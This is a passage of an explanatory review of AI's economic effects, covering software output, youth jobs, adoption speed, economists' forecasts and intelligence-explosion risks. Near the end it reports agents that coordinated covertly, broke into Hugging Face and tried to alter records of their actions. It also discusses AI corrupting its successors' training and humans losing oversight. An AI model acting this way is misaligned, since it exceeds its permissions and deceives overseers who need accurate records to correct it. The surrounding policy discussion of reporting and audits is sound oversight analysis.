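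The company approached its target in the tenth month, but each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, so the number they undid rose along with output. Some damage to a program also takes longer to appear. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound for the industry.

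Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further down the production line. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately. For developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents, they estimate these increases:

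| What they counted | Level compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if the two start with equal weight and human effort stays the same, even unlimited code from AI would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent. This is direct evidence for the weak links in the economic models, at least with the tools available during data collection.

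The gains are smaller still when measured by how much people use the software. Developers have published more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Many of the additional apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The marketplace figures also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the benefit.

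### Productivity and the labour share

American output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The annualised rate for the third quarter alone was 3.6 percent, but quarterly figures are noisy. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, The Tribune reports. AI cannot explain the whole improvement, because the period starts almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth over the latest year was also no faster than the average since 2019.

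An effect as large as the one in software would be hard to see in these totals. If an industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy became 30 percent more productive over three years, national productivity would grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. The Bureau recently revised its estimate of growth for a single quarter by 0.7 points.

The labour share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 percent over the year, about half as fast as productivity. Automation could produce this pattern, but in Nordhaus's data capital's share of income had been rising at the expense of labour's since 2000, long before language models were useful. Layoffs were little changed in September and job openings rose slightly, so the low labour share did not come with mass layoffs.

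### The missing young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Their method was:

1. Rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, and divide them into five groups.
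2. Keep only firms that appear in the records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP don't affect the result.
3. Compare how employment has changed in more and less exposed occupations since November 2022, separately for each age group.

Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 0.89 / 1.10, or 81 percent, of what it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups, which gives the widely quoted gap of 19 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

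A gap of 19 percent measures young workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. If 100 young people work in each group and 10 who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the numbers become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18 percent, although everyone is still employed. In the ADP sample, total employment of this age group fell by only about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew.

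Several details do point to AI. The gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, as AI models improved. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, which is the easiest way for a firm to respond when software can do junior work. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work.

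But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the education an occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The researchers present their findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

### AI or remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Beginners learn more slowly and are harder to supervise at home, so firms that allow remote work have a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do at home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. When occupations are ranked by each of these traits, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77.

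This overlap can bias the results of a study that measures only exposure to AI. If remote work lowered the junior share of new hires by 5 percentage points in occupations highly exposed to it, and AI had no effect, a study that left out remote work would still find that AI exposure predicted a fall of about 3.9 points, because the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could have been due to chance. Firms that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively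 fewer juniors.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different data. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among young graduates. The economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release.

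The timing is strong evidence against AI as the original cause of the decline, but weaker evidence about the later part, since a trend can begin for one reason and continue for another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after allowing for remote work, and their data run to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's end in 2025. The two teams also measure different things. The junior share of new hires can fall when firms increase their hiring of experienced people, even if they hire as many beginners as before.

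The two causes may also have worked together. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) suggests that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate routine tasks that a machine could do. If so, a firm might have replaced its juniors with AI only because it had first moved their work online, and there would be no clear way to say which cause was responsible.

Some observations would help to separate the explanations:

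| Where to look | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that bring everyone back to the office | Junior hiring stays low | Junior hiring recovers |
| Office-bound jobs that AI does well | Junior hiring falls | Little change |
| Remote jobs that AI does badly | Little change | Junior hiring falls |
| All exposed jobs, if AI improves while remote work stays level | The gap keeps widening | The gap levels off |

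The widening gap in 2026 favours AI over remote work as the explanation, though not decisively, because firms may take years to adapt their hiring to remote work. A large employer could test this better by introducing AI agents in randomly chosen branches and comparing how many beginners each branch hires. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is less informative, because firms that are already growing or cutting costs may be more likely to adopt it.

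### The graduates of 2026

If AI had closed off entry-level work, unemployment might be unusually high among people who left university in 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with graduates of the same age in earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always rises when students finish their degrees. They also compared these recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

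The unemployment rate of recent graduates was 7.3 percent, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, a Greek news report on Fairlie and Wu's study. The rate was higher than a year earlier but within the normal range, and it had not risen significantly compared with the other groups. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations suited to remote work.

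Their result rules out a very large jump in unemployment, but a household survey could miss a smaller one. In a random sample of 1,000 graduates with a true unemployment rate of 7.3 percent, the measured rate would often be off by more than a percentage point.

The result is also compatible with the 19 percent gap, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a New York Fed figure that about 42 percent of recent American graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, though this rate was also high before AI spread. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. Since young people without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed occupations, a weaker economy probably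 explains part of young people's trouble finding work.

### Pay, and the rest of the world

The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted the number of young people they employ but not their base pay. Lambert and Schindler cite two other studies. One linked Danish surveys of AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The other used résumés and job advertisements and found that starting wages for junior positions fell by 6.3 percent in exposed firms. Studies of average pay can miss a fall in wages if firms stop hiring their lowest-paid workers, because the average then rises even though nobody gets a raise.

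There is much less evidence from poorer countries. Since 2023, youth unemployment has risen in eight of the eleven world regions the International Labour Organization tracks, according to *The Capability Transfer*, but many things other than AI could be responsible. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code so they could compare its use across countries. They warn that uneven uptake could widen income gaps. This would be an early form of the divergence Trammell and Patel expect under full automation, but the cause would be slow adoption, which poor countries can still correct.

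Even where AI creates jobs, they may appear later than the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines American firms from 1978 onwards and separates those that already existed from those founded later. Each new generation of firms keeps about 80 percent of the jobs it starts with, so jobs in new firms build up gradually. At that rate, if automation eliminated four jobs at existing firms at once and led new firms to create one extra job a year, it would take five years to replace the four. Studies of a fixed group of firms, such as the ADP sample, leave out new firms, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar results when they allow firms to enter and leave the sample.

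### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be quick while changes in working practices remain slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

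Electricity is the classic precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied roughly 55 percent. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories had been built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly in the 1920s.

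Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that computers paid off only in firms that also reorganised their work and trained their staff.

One can compare the speed of adoption by assuming an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. The first row below uses the rise from 18 percent of firms to 21 percent in about five months, and the second assumes the latest figure was really 20 percent:

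| | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI in American firms, now at 21% | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| AI in American firms, now at 20% | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| Electric motors in factories, starting from 21% | 8.4 | 22 |

Firms are starting to use AI two to three times as fast as factories adopted electric motors, though a one-point error in the survey would shift the dates in this comparison by years. The comparison also overstates AI's relative speed, because the figures for motors measure how much of the work electricity did, while the survey counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI once in two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same objection to earlier surveys, which found that many people used AI but few used it for much of their working time.

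People who expect faster change can reply that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. It can write the code that connects it to a company's old systems and show new users how to use it. Firms also don't have to wait for power lines, because they can use AI over the internet. Evidence from the software company that He and colleagues studied gives this argument some support. When human reviewers became a bottleneck there, automated review took over much of their work within months. But the gain in output barely appeared in the company's older code, much as electric motors did little for factories designed around steam.

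If AI were already speeding up its own adoption, growth in the number of firms using it should be accelerating. The Census data show no sign of this, as the rise from 18 to 21 percent amounts to about 45 percent a year, compared with 68 percent under the old question. Some slowing is normal once the most willing firms have adopted a technology, and AI may be spreading faster within firms than between them, which can't be seen in a count of firms. So far, the data fit a technology that is spreading quickly by historical standards but still depends on people to reorganise their work.

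### Why weak totals say little about later

The small effects on national output are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by 2026, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s because almost everyone in the debate would have predicted them. A forecaster might give very rapid change within ten years a 30 percent chance, and think that small effects in 2026 were 90 percent likely if such change is coming and 98 percent likely if it isn't. Seeing small effects should then lower the forecast only to about 28 percent.

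A small effect this year is also compatible with AI's effect growing quickly or not at all. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year, its contribution in five years will be 3.2 points if it doubles annually and 0.1 if it stays constant. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from one year's figure, and errors in the statistics would hide the difference for the first two or three years.

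Smith, writing on Noahpinion, doubts that steady improvement in AI must produce steady economic growth. He thinks a technology usually does little for an industry until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and that the industry's productivity then rises very quickly for a short time. He cites research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines. National growth could jump with little warning if many industries reached that point within the same few years, but if they reached it one after another, the gains would average out to a modest increase.

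Such a jump would probably be visible in software production before it reached the national accounts. Releases have risen far less than code because people still do the later stages. If AI agents could also review changes, choose features and find customers, releases and actual use would start to catch up with the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues' figures show no sign of that yet, but their May 2026 paper covers tools that developers have since replaced with better ones.

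## Forecasts of the economic and social effects

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy combines two guesses: how capable AI will become, and what capable AI would do to growth and jobs. Two people who expect 2.5 percent growth could have opposite reasons. One might doubt that AI will improve much, while the other expects very capable AI that most businesses are slow to adopt. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used conditional forecasts to separate the two guesses. They asked people how likely three AI scenarios were and what would happen to the American economy in each.

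### Growth, jobs and wealth in three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to recruit the economists and AI specialists. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the group as a whole, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups. This changed the results little.

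The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people, and leave open how widely anyone uses it:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
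- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

AI specialists did not expect faster AI progress than economists did. They gave a 62 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

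The next table gives the economists' median forecasts, with 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets where available. The participation rate is the share of adults who work or are looking for work. The ranges for this rate come from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, which reproduces figures from the study.

| | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
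|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 58.3% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists' median growth forecast for the years to 2030 was 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one. They expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2 percent in the slow scenario, 57.0 percent in the moderate one and 55.0 percent in the rapid one. The difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs lost to AI. The economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

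Rapid progress would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than the overall forecast implies, but it would make the median household only 7 percent richer. Labour's share of income would fall to 45 percent.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect growth of 3.5 percent by the late 2040s, close to the American average of about 4 percent during the post-war boom. They gave slow adoption as the main reason for not expecting more, and also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The other groups expect faster growth: 4.0 percent for superforecasters, 4.5 for the public and 5.3 for AI specialists, whose range is 2.3 to 9.3.

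The public wants more government action than economists do, although the two groups make similar forecasts. A job guarantee is supported by 57 percent of the public and 14 percent of economists, who prefer retraining. The economists expect a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labor force participation by two percentage points and leave growth unchanged.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

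METR's Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about future AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and dividing up the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread:

| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
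| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| What growth will be in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |

Almost all of the disagreement among economists is about the economy rather than AI. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that attributes the table's whole top row, about 5 percent, to disagreement about AI. Most of that row reflects individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen, so disagreement about AI accounts for even less.

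A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises expected growth by only about 0.13 percentage points, because the economists don't expect growth in the rapid scenario to be very different from growth in the others. But when they all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

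The result applies only to people who think like this sample. Among people who expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent, the same difference in probability would change expected growth by almost 4 points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so one economist may assume that AI then stops improving, while another imagines far more capable systems by 2050. Some of the apparent disagreement about the economy of 2050 may therefore be disagreement about AI after 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have read the scenarios differently, but they think the effect was limited.

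They also suspect that the historical data displayed during the survey made the forecasts closer to past trends. However, later evidence about AI might not change the economic forecasts much. In February 2026, a different expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar forecasts of its effects.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect far more change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress, at the pace of the last century, in less than ten years. Their argument is:

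1. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year.
2. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold each year.
3. The number of AI researchers of a given ability that the world can run therefore grows 25-fold each year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent.
4. If these trends last until AI does as much research as people, total research effort will then grow at close to AI's rate.

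One can check the conclusion by adding up the effort. If human research grows by 4 percent a year, the next hundred years will contain as much research as 1,260 years at today's level. Starting from the point where AI and people do equal amounts, AI alone would match that total after:

| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 25-fold | 2.6 |
| 5-fold | 4.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.7 |

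The argument therefore holds even if the growth rate is wrong by a large margin. The last row assumes that software stops improving. The middle row uses the rate at which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect effective training compute to grow over a decade, given limits such as the supply of power. Effective compute counts both additional chips and better algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25-fold conservative because developers could make AI researchers smarter as well as run more of them.

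The weaker assumption is that a lack of research effort holds technology back. New drugs also need trials, and new power stations need builders. If a tenth of the time that a century of progress takes is waiting that nobody can shorten, that progress will take at least ten years, however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. A century's progress within a decade is therefore much more plausible in some fields than in all of them.

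### How far apart the projections are

MacAskill and Moorhouse's premise is that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. If that also brought a century's worth of economic growth at 2 percent a year, income per person would rise sevenfold in those ten years, or by 22 percent a year. Karger's economists forecast growth of only 3.5 percent a year for a similar scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into months.

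O'Neill and colleagues plotted five published projections of world income per person to 2050 on one chart. They range from Acemoglu's modest growth, through wide adoption of AI and Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, to an intelligence explosion, and the fifth is human extinction. Small differences in growth rates matter over 25 years, and these differences are large:

| Projection | Growth per year | Size after 25 years |
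|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 2% | 2% | 1.6 times |
| Economists' overall forecast | 2.5% | 1.9 times |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 2.4 times |
| AI specialists, rapid scenario | 5.3% | 3.6 times |
| Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy | 18% | 63 times |
| Intelligence explosion | 30% | About 700 times |

The last two rows exaggerate what could happen by 2050 because they assume that fast growth starts immediately. But even if growth of 30 percent a year started ten years later, the economy would still grow about 50-fold in the remaining fifteen years.

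The average of such projections is misleading. Someone might see a 5 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth and otherwise expect 2.5 percent. After 25 years, the economy would be about 706 times its starting size in the first case and 1.9 times in the second. The median forecast is 1.9 times, but the average is 37 times, which is far from both outcomes.

Different assumptions about AGI explain only part of the gap between projections, because the economists in Karger's study still forecast moderate growth when told to assume very capable AI. Estimates of AI's yearly contribution to productivity growth also vary widely without AGI, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 1.3 points at the top of the OECD's range for highly exposed countries.

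### What growth figures leave out

An economy can grow while people lose the ability to direct it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), the source of the estimate of 1.39 for r, examines this possibility. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about automated research, but their companies have an interest in how governments regulate it.

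The paper describes the evidence for an explosion as preliminary and mixed. Training runs can take three months or more, and nobody knows how far developers can work around that. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. The estimate of r may be too high because it comes from years when computing power was growing quickly. Economists have tested the underlying equations only on growth of a few percent a year. Even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

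If an explosion happens, institutions may be too slow to respond. With the paper's central values, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace then takes five weeks, and a regulator who needs a year to write a rule has to anticipate ten years of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the US would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

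AI could help governments decide faster, but it wouldn't speed up threats and defences equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines, both of which AI could help design. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

The second danger is that people lose oversight of AI research. As they do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the skill to fix them. An AI system with goals of its own could then corrupt the training of its successors. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated through a message board they had improvised. They broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to alter the records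 of what they had done. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it would go unnoticed, since people did find out. This danger would not show up in productivity statistics, because a company that dismissed its human reviewers and produced as much as before would look more productive.

An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power in a few companies or states. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI system needs 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research, OpenAI could match the daily work of 20 million researchers, while leading developers employ only thousands. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert AI will cost no more to run than today's models. A government with such a workforce could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who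 feared this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who automate the work of officials and soldiers need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

Rivals can limit this danger by catching up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The wealth share in Karger's survey would not show how concentrated control of AI was, since the richest 10 percent could hold 80 percent of wealth regardless of how many companies controlled advanced AI.

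Growth forecasts may also miss damage to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that the usual forecasting method adds up savings on separate tasks and leaves out slow changes in what a society understands. For example, programmers who get answers from AI may work faster but stop answering questions on public forums, where others used to learn. The paper proposes treating a lasting gap between rising private productivity and falling public contributions as a warning sign.

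### Reporting and oversight

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports from the leading AI companies, because developers use new systems internally before the public sees them. The reports would cover how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how the company divides its spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. They would also describe who decides to give AI systems more responsibility, how people supervise them, and what has gone wrong. Outside auditors could check systems before companies use them internally, or work on site at the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

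The paper also suggests limits on how fast capabilities may increase, isolated networks for some automated research, and ways to pause particular work in data centres. It warns that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Reporting is the easiest proposal to defend, because the information would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened.

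### Early indicators

Karger's economists also forecast several quantities that could help to tell the scenarios apart before 2030:

| | Starting value | Slow, 2030 | Moderate, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
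| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | Researchers who survey workers |
| AI's share of American electricity | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | Researchers who estimate data centres' use |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that output per hour grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which fits the slow scenario. But it puts the labour share for that quarter at 53.0 percent, already below what the economists expected by 2030 even with moderate progress. Revisions to the data may explain part of the drop, and the labour share was falling long before modern AI, so the latest figure alone is not good evidence of rapid progress.

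Productivity growth can also rise too late to warn of rapid AI progress. The 3.2 percent in the rapid scenario is a five-year average, which could result from three years of 2 percent growth followed by two years of 5 percent. During the first three years, the economy would look as if AI were progressing slowly. Youth unemployment is a poor guide because an ordinary recession can raise it by more than the two points that separate slow from rapid progress.

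The share of working hours assisted by AI should be more informative, because the rapid forecast is three times the slow one. It measures use rather than benefit, so it is best read alongside productivity. If use rises quickly and productivity doesn't, the delay comes from how businesses use AI, as the sceptical economists expect.

The earliest signs of an intelligence explosion would appear inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on automated research, but they choose what to release. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has precisely defined when an explosion begins. To monitor the concentration of power, outsiders can track how far open models lag behind closed ones, as Epoch AI does. They should measure that lag in capability as well as in months, because the capability gap can grow even if the lag stays at four months.
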